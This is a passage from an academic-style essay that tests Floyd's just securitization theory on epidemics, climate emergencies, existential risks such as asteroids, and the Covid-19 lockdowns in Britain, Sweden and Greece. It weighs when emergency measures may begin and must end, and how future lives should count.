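A significant fall in infections may still be too slow. Suppose the campaign reduces new infections by 5 per cent a week, starting from 1,000 a week. The ordinary measures would not have failed by Floyd's test, but weekly infections would take about three months to halve, and more than 9,000 people would catch the disease in that time. The test would work better if officials decided beforehand how fast infections had to fall.

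The climate disaster scenario is set in January 2037. Researchers have reliably identified climate change as the driver of two violent conflicts in Africa and the direct cause of at least one epidemic, which together have killed 200,000 people. The emergency response is a binding emissions regime for every member of the United Nations. A new body working with the Security Council would enforce it, and countries that refused would face heavy sanctions and expulsion from international institutions. Governments would need powers to monitor energy use, inspect businesses and restrict driving and flying.

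Floyd counts a binding treaty like the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as ordinary politics rather than an emergency measure. Her emergency regime differs mainly in how strict it is and how governments enforce it.

Ordinary climate policy fails if it does not cut emissions enough for global temperatures to stabilize. Floyd thinks that finding out whether it has failed could take months, possibly 18 or more. Analysts would have to collect data from many countries, and emissions could fall temporarily for reasons other than policy, such as a recession or lower demand for heating in summer.

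It is less clear when this trial should begin. Floyd describes the ordinary alternative as much like the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which countries set their own targets and put pressure on those that fall short. If that policy were still in place in 2037 and emissions were still too high, it would already have had more than twenty years to work. Another 18 months would make sense only for a new policy, such as a binding treaty like the Montreal Protocol.

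### Why the death toll does not set the deadline

Floyd rejects the idea that emergency action should be required sooner when a threat is lethal or affects more people. If the deadline depended on the number of people affected, the world would have to take emergency action on the climate sooner than Millville did on its drought, simply because Millville has only 500,000 inhabitants. Lethal threats are also not always worse than non-lethal ones, since saving 500 people from severe harm may do more good than preventing 15 deaths.

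She mainly argues that the length of the trial matters only once emergency measures are already permissible. By then, each threat has met the macro-proportionality requirement, meaning it is bad enough to justify the harm of the response, and this puts all such threats "on a level playing field". She makes an exception when an actor can deal with only one of two threats to equal numbers of people, in which case it should usually choose the more harmful one.

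Lethality can affect how long a government should wait to find out whether a policy has failed, even though, as this argument shows, it does not determine how long the policy takes to fail. Suppose it takes six weeks to get clear figures on outbreaks in two cities, and emergency measures would save 1,000 lives a week in one city and ten in the other. Waiting the full six weeks would lead to 6,000 avoidable deaths in the first city and 60 in the second, for the same gain in certainty. Floyd's requirement not to endanger people unnecessarily seems to call for an earlier decision in the first city.

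The relevant number is how many people would die because of delay, which can be very different from the death toll so far. In Climate disaster, 200,000 people have died, but emergency cuts in emissions would save few lives during the next 18 months because the climate responds slowly. In Dengue threat, a curfew might start to save children within weeks.

The origin of a threat does not fix the deadline either. Floyd points out that the security services often cannot identify a lone terrorist until after the attack, so the chance to bargain with human beings is not always a reason to wait longer. Failure is also hard to measure in the case of terrorism. Her test is whether the number of attacks, including foiled ones, goes down, but nobody knows how many people are still planning one.

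A government and its critics may therefore disagree about whether ordinary measures have had long enough. Floyd proposes that the government publish the reasons on both sides and ask what a reasonable person would conclude. She also wants states to record which ordinary measures they tried against each threat and for how long, so that past cases can guide later ones, as precedents do in common law. These records would make excuses easier to spot, though the government would still be judging its own case. Floyd adds that if a government wrongly decides it has a duty to act, the emergency measures are still permissible.

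### How emergency measures must end

Starting emergency measures is usually a choice, but ending them is always a duty once the threat has gone, because no just cause remains. Floyd sets out criteria for when and how they should end and what should follow. Just emergency measures must stop when the original threat and any related new ones have been neutralized, while unjust ones must stop immediately. Ideally, the government publicly announces the end and drops both the measures and the language of emergency at once. It should then take restorative measures suited to the case to avoid a renewed emergency or a backlash.

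The police in the port city would remove the checkpoints and lose their special powers on the day the government announced the end of the quarantine. Restorative measures could include compensation for lost wages and extra clinics for patients whose cancer treatment had to wait. Floyd judges how well a government ends a quarantine separately from whether it was justified in starting one.

If the quarantine stops being proportionate, it becomes unjust, and the government must end it immediately, even if the virus is still spreading.

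### Dangers that never go away

The timing criterion is hardest to apply to a danger that people can reduce but not remove. Suppose someone publishes a cheap method for making a lethal virus, and nobody can erase that knowledge. A government responds with surprise inspections of private laboratories and secret monitoring of their orders. Without any controls, the chance of an attack that kills ten million people would be 2 per cent each year. The emergency measures reduce this to 0.1 per cent. Ten years later, better vaccines and ordinary licensing would keep the risk at 0.3 per cent without the emergency measures.

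It makes more sense to call a threat "neutralized" when it is no longer probable enough to count as existential in Floyd's sense. If the danger had to disappear, the emergency could never end. The government should base this judgement on the 0.3 per cent risk that would remain under ordinary controls, because the emergency measures themselves are keeping the risk down to 0.1 per cent.

Whether 0.3 per cent is low enough depends partly on the period that officials consider. It may look tolerable for one year, but over fifty years it adds up to a chance of about 14 per cent. Keeping the emergency measures in place throughout would reduce that to about 5 per cent. Floyd's phrase "sufficiently high probability" sets neither a threshold nor a period. The same difficulty arises in deciding when to end Covid-19 measures, since the virus never disappeared, and when to lift a ban on superintelligent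 AI, since the methods for building it would still be known.

Macro-proportionality may not end the emergency either. In this example, the emergency measures prevent an average of 20,000 more deaths a year than ordinary controls would. Officials could cite that figure every year and renew the measures indefinitely. The harm of surveillance is harder to count, and it may fall mainly on a minority whose losses barely affect a national total. People may also get used to the inspections. If most reasonable people come to accept them in normal times, the inspections no longer count as extraordinary under Floyd's definition, so her criteria stop applying to what is now a permanent practice.

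Officials who kept reapplying the tests for starting might notice this in time, but they are often the same people who hold the powers.

A sunset clause, which makes a power expire on a set date unless someone renews it, forces a decision but does not guarantee a serious one. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency every year for decades. Floyd's timing criterion might even help justify such renewals, because it allows measures to continue against "related new" threats, which a government can usually find.

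De Londras describes a similar pattern in her response to Floyd. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every member state to change its criminal law to combat terrorist financing. Later obligations covered incitement, airline passenger data and biometric databases. Some UN counterterrorism bodies have time-limited mandates, but de Londras says these are "always renewed". She thinks there is no turning back, partly because so many institutions and budgets now depend on this work.

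Floyd replies that ending the emergency over terrorism would be politically difficult but not impossible. She suggests redirecting security institutions towards another real threat, though she doubts whether that would be morally justifiable. Doing so might end this emergency, but it would keep the same institutions in place and give them a reason to look for the next one. A stricter sunset clause would fit her theory better. It would let a measure continue only if officials showed, with new evidence, that the measure still passed the tests for introducing it. In the laboratory example, they would have to compare the inspections with the vaccines and licensing available now, and could not rely on the 2 per cent risk that justified the inspections ten years earlier.

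## Whether a risk to all humanity can justify emergency measures

Floyd illustrates her criteria with epidemics, droughts and terrorist attacks, which have happened often enough for officials to know roughly what to expect. Human extinction has never happened, and some of its possible causes do not yet exist. Extinction would also prevent the birth of far more people than it killed, and no government represents everyone it would affect. These features make it harder to judge whether a threat is real, how much good an emergency measure would do, and who may act on humanity's behalf.

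### Threats and risks

Olaf Corry, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which concern the conditions that make harm possible. People defend themselves against threats, but they respond to risks by governing those conditions over the long term. For example, nuclear missiles in flight are a threat, while thousands of warheads on high alert, with warning systems that might register sunlight on clouds as a launch, are a risk. Corry calls the politics of risk "riskification" and considers it a separate process from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers.

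One policy can respond to both a threat and a risk. In his exchange with Floyd, Roe gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American and British governments argued that Saddam Hussein, a known enemy, would acquire more weapons of mass destruction and use them against his neighbours. They also argued that such weapons might spread to terrorists, but nobody could say which terrorists or when. Removing Saddam would eliminate the threat he posed, but it could only make the spread of weapons less likely.

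A condensed version of Floyd's criteria requires a current existential threat, which seems to rule out most existential risks. *Just Initiation of Securitization* (Floyd 2019) considers whether a government may act pre-emptively against future threats. Her examples elsewhere suggest that a threat can be current before it causes any harm. In one case from *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, reliable intelligence indicates that terrorist cells are planning attacks on a country that has so far escaped them. Floyd says the case could satisfy her criteria for starting emergency measures. Her article on last resort also mentions an asteroid on course for Earth as a threat with no human source. Such an asteroid would be a threat from the day astronomers established its course, even if the impact were thirty years away.

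On this reading, a distant danger can count as a threat, but only if something already exists that will probably cause the harm unless someone intervenes. A group that is building a lethal virus is a threat, whereas the general progress of biology, which may one day help such a group, is a risk. Climate change also fits this reading because its cause is already in the atmosphere. E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* describes it as largely a problem for the future but says it is too early to rule out exceptional measures.

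Floyd's criteria limit a government to ordinary politics until there is a threat, but some catastrophes might unfold too fast for anyone to respond once their cause exists. If a virus could spread around the world before any laboratory detected it, a government that waited for a threat would act too late. Ordinary politics does, however, include treaties, licensing laws and criminal penalties.

Hobson and Corry (2023) argue in *Existential security* that relaxing this restriction would be dangerous. Treating risks as security problems may help governments prepare for them, but it could also produce "a deeper and wider securitisation than anyone would originally have wished for". Conditions that make harm possible exist almost everywhere and rarely disappear, so emergency measures against them would have no natural limit. Their main example is Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance.

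### How probable a threat must be

Even when a cause exists, Floyd requires a "sufficiently high probability" of harm without giving a figure. Suppose a government sets the threshold at 1 per cent. It may then take emergency measures against a 2 per cent chance that a flood will wipe out a village of 500 people, but not against a 0.9 per cent chance that a virus will kill everyone on Earth, which seems perverse. The government could lower the threshold as the number of people in danger rises, but a large enough catastrophe would then meet it at almost any probability. The just-reason test would repeat macro-proportionality, which already multiplies the size of a harm by its probability.

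A good reason to keep the two tests separate is that a probability threshold limits how often governments impose needless emergencies, which an expected death toll cannot do. In the port city, doing nothing would have led to about 16,400 expected deaths, and thousands of people were almost certain to die. A one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction has a much higher expected death toll, but 999 times out of 1,000 nobody dies and the emergency measures do harm without any benefit. If the world faced fifty independent risks of this size and declared an emergency over each, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that even one of the emergencies was needed.

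The quality of the evidence matters as well as the number. Nathalie Rataj doubts that Floyd's way of identifying threats is good enough in her master's thesis at Central European University, *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory* (2022). She asks how much certainty is enough and who should judge. She concentrates on intentional threats, which Floyd assesses by comparing what an adversary says with what it does, and by looking at capabilities such as weapons, military budgets and available personnel.

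Rataj argues that this evidence is often ambiguous. A frightened state may buy the same tanks as an aggressive one and make equally hostile speeches. Its neighbours then arm themselves too, and states that all want peace can end up at war. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Counting weapons or fighters also doesn't establish how many are too many. Floyd wrote that al-Qaeda would remain an existential threat to individuals in the West as long as it could recruit jihadists. Rataj objects that, taken to the extreme, this would make a single recruit enough. She also points out that scholars who tried to establish the warring parties' intentions in Yugoslavia used information that became available only after the wars, whereas officials have to decide without such information.

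Floyd can accept much of this, because her standard is evidence-relative and does not require certainty. The security dilemma is a worse problem for her. Suppose two nuclear powers each have good evidence that the other is preparing a first strike, and both are wrong. Each has a just reason for emergency measures, and when one puts its missiles on alert, it gives the other more reason to fear an attack. They could cause the war that both were trying to prevent. Macro-proportionality would restrain them only if each counted the other's likely reaction among the harms of its own measures.

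Rataj would rather stop searching for objective threats and examine securitization as a process, including who makes a security claim, which audiences accept it and who is accountable for the results. Examining the process may help expose a dishonest claim, but it cannot establish whether a danger is real. Her objections about intentions also do not apply to natural dangers, for which the evidence can be much better.

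In December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. Early calculations showed a small chance of it hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. An international warning network alerted governments when the estimate passed 1 per cent, and on 18 February 2025 NASA's figure reached 3.1 per cent. Within a week, further observations had reduced the estimate to a few thousandths of 1 per cent.

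The rise came from better observations, not from a change in the asteroid's orbit. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long. Earth is about 12,750 kilometres wide, so it covers roughly 1 per cent of that line. Better observations then shorten the line to 425,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the planet now covers 3 per cent, and the estimated probability of impact has tripled. The next observations shorten the line again, and Earth is no longer on it. A rising probability followed by a sudden fall is therefore normal for an asteroid that is going to miss.

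2024 YR4 was never an existential risk in Bostrom's sense because it was far too small. But for the residents of a city in its path, it would have been an existential threat in Floyd's sense if 3 per cent was probable enough. If a government had responded on 18 February by ordering a city to evacuate permanently, the order would have failed the chance-of-success test whatever probability threshold applied, because a less harmful alternative would have protected the residents just as well. The government had almost eight years, so it could have kept observing the asteroid and evacuated the city later if necessary.

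The decision would have been harder if the estimate had still been 3 per cent in the spring, when the asteroid became too faint for most telescopes. It would not return to view until 2028, and a mission to deflect it might have needed to begin before then. In general, the case for waiting depends on whether better evidence will arrive while there is still time to act. Astronomers can usually predict when that will happen for an asteroid, but for many other dangers, including an AI catastrophe, nobody knows which observation would settle the matter or when to expect it.

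### Possible people and astronomical numbers

Suppose a danger passes the probability test and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people now alive. The expected number of deaths is eight million, which alone could justify severe measures. A policy that halved the risk would save four million lives on average and could be proportionate even if it caused considerable harm.

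Many writers on existential risk also count the people who would never be born, which makes the calculated loss far larger. In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom assumes that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each of them lives for a century, that makes 10^16 future lives, or ten million billion. Bostrom considers this a low estimate because it leaves out space settlement.

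| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 10^16 future people |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 10 million |

Suppose an emergency measure would kill ten million people and reduce the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. If only living people count, it is grossly disproportionate, because it saves 800,000 lives on average. Counting future people as well makes its expected benefit 100,000 times its death toll. The measure would then appear proportionate even if it killed four billion people, provided the survivors could rebuild. Even reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion, which nobody could measure, would balance ten million deaths.

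A probability threshold does not prevent this result, because it applies to the threat and not to how much a measure reduces the threat. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would pass any plausible threshold, and a government could then defend a terrible policy on the grounds that the policy reduced that chance by one in a billion. The chance-of-success test would not rule out the policy either, because it only ranks the options.

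The remaining condition is macro-proportionality. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd adopts Helen Frowe's argument that a country with almost no chance of repelling an invader must not seriously harm bystanders, because so small a chance of success cannot outweigh that harm. This argument works when one country's freedom is at stake, but if 10^16 lives are at stake, even a tiny chance of success outweighs almost any harm.

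Floyd's limit on which goods count could prevent the result, depending on what the government says it is protecting. If a government acts to protect the people now alive, the births that follow from their survival are a side effect, like the fall in burglaries during a curfew, and do not count. But a government could name future generations as the referent object, and their lives would then be the good that macro-proportionality measures. The limit therefore prevents the result only if there is some reason future people cannot be a referent object.

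Floyd's list of possible referent objects includes individuals and non-human species but not the human species as such, so the theory seems to treat humanity as a large number of individuals. The case for protecting future people depends largely on whether they will exist anyway. Suppose buried nuclear waste will poison a valley's water in 2150. People will probably be living there then, and they will need clean water as much as anyone does now. It would be arbitrary to deny them protection because we don't yet know who they will be. Floyd's remark that the Clinton administration's measures fell short of protecting future generations suggests she would agree.

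The 10^16 people in the calculation are different because they will exist only if humanity survives. If humanity dies out, they will never be born, so they will not be sick or oppressed or have unmet needs. It is hard to see how something can threaten the survival of people who never exist. As worded, her criteria therefore favour counting future people who will be born whatever the government does and leaving out those whose existence is at stake.

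The future of humanity could still matter to the theory indirectly. Living people may need to believe that others will come after them, since much of what they do, from medical research to raising children, would otherwise lose some of its point. But the value this gives to humanity's future depends on the needs of the living, so it cannot reach a million times the value of their lives.

Philosophers who think that additional good lives make the world better will find this too restrictive. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only total extinction ends human history. If only living people count, killing everyone adds just 80 million deaths to a toll of more than 7.9 billion. A theory that counts only those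 extra deaths leaves out what many people find most terrible about extinction.

Even if possible people are excluded from the calculation, their absence may still be a loss. Floyd's criteria determine when a government may do serious harm to people in an emergency. A government could give great weight to humanity's long-term future when it funds vaccine research or negotiates arms control, and still deny that this future justifies killing or confining people alive today. Those people can suffer if a government declares an emergency by mistake, and estimates of future population are too speculative to justify that suffering.

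If future lives do count, the conduct criteria have to rule out atrocities, and they can rule out some. Officials must respect certain human rights however much good they expect to do, so they may not massacre innocent people to reduce the chance of extinction. Floyd also holds that emergency measures that meet all her criteria do not become more just by saving more people, though they do more good, so a very large number of beneficiaries does not relax the rules.

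But the list of protected rights is short, so a worldwide curfew or permanent censorship might violate none of them and still ruin billions of lives. The least-harm criterion requires measures to do less harm to the referent object than abandoning them would. This would help if the referent object were living people, but it would offer no protection if the referent object included 10^16 future people, since almost any harm to the living would then be small by comparison. The safest way to avoid this result is to exclude merely possible people from the just cause from the start.

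### Acting in humanity's name

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wanted governments to make humanity the object of security policy. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) deals with dangers that humans create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to extinction. He argues that these are security issues because security always means protecting something, whether a state or a species, from threats to its survival. He thinks neither established approach can deal with them. Human security is concerned with the safety of individuals, and national security with the safety of states. National security may even make things worse, since a weapon that makes one country safer can endanger everyone.

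In later work, Sears asked why the great powers so often fail to securitize threats to humanity. He called this "macrosecuritization failure", using Buzan and Wæver's term for securitization on a larger scale than the state, and attributed it to great-power rivalry. When leaders fear one another more than they fear a shared danger, each treats the danger as a question of national advantage. In the 1946 negotiations over nuclear weapons, for example, the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither government trusted the other enough to accept the order it proposed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

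A threat to humanity may satisfy every criterion in Floyd's theory, yet only one state, or none, may act on it. Reducing some existential risks would require nearly all the major powers to act, so emergency measures by one country could do great harm and achieve little.

Hobson and Corry credit Sears with the first explicit definition of "security" in the study of existential risk, but they question whether the concept can be transferred from states to humanity. They point out that it developed around national sovereignty and rivalry between states, and that security institutions are still national. An attempt to secure humanity may therefore extend the methods of national security to the whole planet without changing who controls them. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would carry out the measures and that the interests of the most powerful states would be treated as those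 of humanity.

They also object to treating humanity as a single group. Colonial powers used the words "humanity" and "civilization" to exclude people they classed as savages, and often to justify violence against them. Countries still differ greatly in how much they contribute to global dangers and how exposed they are to them. This objection is stronger for a collapse of civilization, which rich countries might survive better than poor ones, than for extinction, which would kill everyone. In either case, emergency measures could harm some countries more than others. If a group of rich countries closed every advanced biology laboratory outside their borders, they might reduce the danger to everyone, but other countries would lose their medical research.

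Floyd's criteria are poorly suited to detecting this abuse because humanity always qualifies as a just referent object. A military government, which may not use emergency measures to defend its own rule, can say that it is protecting humanity instead. Detecting the abuse then depends mostly on the criterion of right intention. The countries that closed foreign laboratories would look insincere if they kept equally dangerous laboratories of their own open.

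The right intention criterion does not rule out every self-serving emergency measure, though. Officials may honestly believe that the world is safest when their own country is in charge, and this can be more dangerous than cynicism because they will not notice that the belief serves their interests. The macro-proportionality criterion helps because it covers harm to foreigners as well as citizens. But the government that wants to act also estimates the harm, and Floyd does not require the consent of the people affected.

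The same problem arises with proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. One country or a small group could do this alone, and it could change the weather for billions of people who had no say in the decision. Floyd (2023), in *Solar geoengineering*, examines such plans using both just war theory and her own just securitization theory. The lack of a consent requirement matters more for a worldwide measure than for one in a single democracy, where voters can at least remove the government afterwards.

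*Existential security and the governance challenge* (Bernstein, 2023) refers to the "antinomies of securitisation". An antinomy is a conflict between two principles that both seem sound, and emergency action on behalf of humanity involves one. A danger to everyone may require a central authority strong enough to overrule governments that refuse to cooperate. But an authority that powerful could itself endanger everyone, and people would have no other government to turn to.

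Everyone alive has an interest in avoiding extinction, even if powerful states misuse that fact, so Hobson and Corry's objections do not rule out humanity as a referent object. They show, however, that Floyd's theory needs a stronger procedural requirement at this scale. Before acting in humanity's name, a state could be required to publish its evidence, accept the same restrictions as everyone else, and let a body it does not control decide whether the measures continue. If a threat left no time for this, the state could act first and submit to review within a fixed period. A state that refused these conditions might still be right about the danger, but other countries would have little reason to trust it with emergency powers over them.

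## Covid-19 lockdowns

On 23 March 2020 Boris Johnson told people in Britain to stay at home except for a few purposes, such as buying food, getting medical care and exercising once a day. Much of the world was doing something similar. Covid-19 was a global catastrophe. By September 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) had reported 7,059,612 deaths, as Holland and Jarvis note in *COVID-19 and the Limits of Critical Security Theory* (2024). But it was never an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, since humanity's long-term prospects survived it.

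Unlike most measures proposed against catastrophic risks, lockdowns have a full record, so they can be judged both on the evidence of March 2020 and on what is known now. Floyd's criteria call for judging them on the evidence of March 2020, but a judgement based on current knowledge matters more to the next government that faces a new virus.

The British lockdown would fall outside Floyd's theory if judged by her test of existing non-emergency law. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, explains in *Module 2 Report* that ministers relied on existing public health legislation instead of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which Parliament had passed for emergencies. Floyd's other test, whether most reasonable people would reject the measure in normal times, gives a more sensible answer, since it would treat confining most of the population as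 exceptional. The choice of law also reduced parliamentary scrutiny of the lockdown.

### The language of threat and the language of risk

Securitization theorists expect a leader to declare a threat to survival before taking emergency measures. *The Politics of Exceptionalism* (Kirk and McDonald, 2021) instead starts from the lockdowns and border closures of March 2020 in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and then examines how ministers had justified them.

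In Britain the health secretary, Matt Hancock, spoke of a war against "an invisible killer", and Johnson called the virus the biggest threat the country had faced for decades. Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, invoked the Second World War but talked mainly about the risk to vulnerable people. In New Zealand, Jacinda Ardern hardly used the language of security. She spoke of managing the risk that the virus would spread, and did not use the word "threat" in the speeches that set out and confirmed the lockdown. New Zealand had only 102 cases and no deaths when she announced it.

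Kirk and McDonald also doubt that alarming language made the British lockdown possible. Just before Hancock's speech, only 44 per cent of Britons thought the government was handling the outbreak well. During the lockdown, 51 per cent thought it was not being firm enough. Ministers seem to have adopted the language of war to catch up with the public.

These findings challenge the Copenhagen School more than they challenge Floyd. Her definition requires harsh measures and a claim that something's survival is at stake, and Ardern made such a claim when she warned that tens of thousands of New Zealanders would die if the virus spread unchecked. If the theory covered only leaders who talked about threats, a government could escape its criteria by using calmer language. New Zealand is a harder case for Corry, who associates the politics of risk with the long-term management of dangerous conditions,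 because Ardern used the politics of risk to justify one of the strictest lockdowns in the world.

### What officials knew in March 2020

British ministers knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus. On 16 March a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping older people away from others would still leave about 250,000. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson estimated that the epidemic had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, fast enough for infections to more than triple in a week. This rate was within the range his team had explored.

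This was good evidence of a just reason, although the average resident's risk of death was under 1 per cent even if the government did nothing. The virus was a grave danger to people in care homes but a small one to healthy twenty-year-olds. Like the port city's virus, it counts as an existential threat when the population is judged as a whole. The uneven danger does matter when weighing the harms of lockdown, because most of the people under lockdown had much less to fear from the virus than the people the lockdown was meant to save.

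The economist David Paton, a critic of lockdowns, disputes the premise that infections were still growing. In UnHerd (2025), he cites the statistician Simon Wood's finding that infections in England were already falling before each of the three national lockdowns. If Wood is right, the first lockdown was, in hindsight, less necessary than it looked. But deaths follow infections by several weeks, so officials could not have seen such a fall on 23 March, and the finding has little bearing on the judgement they made then.

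### Timing and the 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summed up the response of Britain's four governments as "too little, too late". It rejected the criticism that the governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March 2020. But the government had advised self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing only a week before, and the Inquiry concluded that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, called February 2020 "a lost month". In her view, ministers genuinely and reasonably believed by late March that they had to act, and they had no choice left because of their own earlier failures.

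Earlier neglect made the lockdown easier to justify, as it did the emergency measure in the port city that closed its clinics. Floyd's criteria for starting securitization would permit the March decision without taking the lost month before it into account. Her account of the duty to act does better, because it holds that a government facing a real threat can hardly ever justify doing nothing. Ministers broke that duty in February, and being permitted to lock down in March did not change that.

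It is less clear that they had a duty to lock down. The last-resort test in *The Duty to Secure* normally requires that less harmful options have failed first, and a week was too short to tell whether the advice had failed. Hallett says that no government could have ignored the modelling, so she evidently thinks it was good enough to replace a longer trial of the advice.

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is that locking down on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England by 48 per cent, or about 23,000, in the period to 1 July. The Office for Statistics Regulation's letter *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected in February 2026 that the Inquiry's summary overstated the certainty of this estimate by saying that modelling "has established" the reduction. It also objected that the model brought the voluntary measures forward by a week as well as the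 lockdown, as Ferguson had confirmed.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that "established" was too definitive, but maintained that the conclusion on timing rested on all the evidence rather than on one model.

That reply may be enough to defend an earlier response, but it does not make the 23,000 figure useful for the chance-of-success test, which concerns what compulsion adds to milder measures. If the model moves both the advice and the order a week earlier, it estimates the benefit of acting sooner, and the result does not show how many of those lives the advice alone would have saved.

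Johnston reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (2026) that two other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, make a similar point about the combined effects. They add that the model depends on untestable assumptions about how people would have behaved. Their complaint that the estimate did not come from a published study is weaker, because the Office for Statistics Regulation traced the 48 per cent figure to an academic paper as well as to Ferguson's evidence.

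Paton goes much further in UnHerd, citing a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. Whether lockdowns were macro-proportionate depends heavily on which is closer to the truth, that figure or the Imperial projection.

Seven weeks of lockdown for Great Britain's 65 million people comes to about 8.75 million years of life under restriction. Suppose that everyone whose life the lockdown saved lived for another ten years.

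| Assumption about the lockdown | Deaths prevented | Years of life saved | Lockdown is worthwhile if it makes a week worse by less than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It cut deaths from 250,000 to 50,000 | 200,000 | 2 million | 23% |
| It cut deaths by 3%, to 50,000 | about 1,500 | about 15,000 | 0.2% |

Many people would call the lockdown proportionate on the first assumption, but hardly anyone would on the second. Neither assumption is reliable. Report 9 did not account for people staying at home voluntarily, so it overstated the additional effect of compulsion. The 3 per cent figure is an average across countries and policies, and the effect may be much larger where infections are tripling every week. The calculation also leaves out lost schooling and late cancer diagnoses, as well as the deaths that would have followed if hospitals had been overwhelmed.

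In March 2020, officials had only something like the first estimate, which counts in their favour. On the available evidence, the lockdown may have been likely to do more good than harm, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the four governments had seriously examined its wider effects on society, work and the economy.

### Sweden's voluntary approach

Sweden is the obvious test of whether a less harmful policy would have worked. Its government relied mainly on recommendations and individual responsibility, and added some legal restrictions on businesses quite late. Larsson (2021), in *The Swedish Covid-19 strategy and voluntary compliance*, argues that politicians and officials were unwilling to break established constitutional and procedural rules. Larsson sees this as a democracy following its own rules under pressure, though securitization theorists might call it a failed securitization.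 In Floyd's terms, it was mostly ordinary politics.

The best measure for comparing countries is excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be expected in normal years. It doesn't depend on how countries record Covid deaths, and it includes deaths caused by lockdowns. The WHO estimated in 2022 that excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 averaged about 56 a year per 100,000 people in Sweden, 109 in Britain and roughly zero in Norway. The gap between Sweden and its neighbours is narrower in counts that run to the end of 2022, because deaths in Norway and Finland rose later.

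Both sides can therefore find a comparison that favours them. Larsson notes that Sweden had higher mortality than the other Nordic countries, though not necessarily higher than in the rest of Europe. Paton stresses that Sweden's excess mortality was among the lowest in western Europe, and that the Imperial modellers had expected an unprecedented loss of life there without a lockdown.

Sweden avoided mass death without a stay-at-home order, so not every country had to choose between the two. This does not show that Britain would have done as well with advice alone. Swedes trust their authorities more than most Europeans do and are more likely to live alone, and a country with spare hospital capacity can tolerate more infections. Norway and Finland are more similar to Sweden in these respects, and they did better in the first two years with stricter measures. Even that comparison cannot isolate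 the effect of compulsion, because the virus reached countries at different times and in different numbers.

Nobody had these results in March 2020, but governments had some of them by the autumn, along with better testing and a clearer understanding of the virus. Britain's later lockdowns therefore need a stronger justification. Hallett found that Scotland used strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. She thinks a short "circuit breaker" in England in September might have shortened the November lockdown or made it unnecessary. A similar measure in Wales came too late to do much good.

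The lockdown of January 2021 had an advantage over the earlier ones because vaccination had begun, and a person who avoided infection for two months might be protected for good. In March 2020, nobody knew whether a lockdown would prevent deaths or only postpone them.

### Greece in the first wave

A published study applies Floyd's criteria to Greece between 26 February and 15 June 2020. It draws on the natural sciences to establish whether the threat was real, and on 85 statements and legal documents to assess the government's aims and conduct. The Greek lockdown passes on every point:

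- There was an existential threat.
- The government sincerely intended to counter it.
- The good of protecting lives and public health outweighed the harm of suspending liberties.
- The measures did not cause more insecurity than they were meant to remove.
- The response was proportionate to the threat.
- It respected the human rights of the people it protected.

The finding on sincerity has support beyond official speeches. Greece had barely emerged from a ten-year economic crisis, yet it closed all schools and universities on 10 March, restaurants and museums on 13 March and shops on 16 March. The government could have looked decisive with less costly measures. *COVID-19 in Greece* (Papadimos, 2020) reports a minister's statement that the government had preferred "a significant financial sacrifice" to losing lives.

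The finding on rights is more doubtful. Greece began lifting its restrictions in May 2020, but *Killing me Softly?* describes asylum seekers as a pronounced exception. Floyd's rights criterion covers everyone the measures affect, not only the protected majority. If officials had no medical reason to keep restricting asylum seekers, they also breached the rule that emergency measures must end when the threat does.

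None of the six findings compares the lockdown with a milder policy. Greece had very few deaths that spring, but it also acted early, and early advice might have achieved part of that result. The favourable verdict also does not apply to later measures. Sotiropoulos, Huliaras and Karadag (2021) judge in *Greece Report* that the second lockdown, in the winter of 2020–21, was less successful than the first. *Securitization Gaps in Greece* (2025) associates initial stability with longer-term damage to democracy.

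Ruskova (2022), in *The ‘War’ on COVID-19 and the Global Impact on Human Security*, is far more sceptical and suggests that many of Floyd's criteria may never have been met. However, she covers the worldwide response over two years, and such a broad verdict is hard to defend because measures differed so much between countries and within the same country from one year to the next.

### Schools, borders, vaccines and police powers

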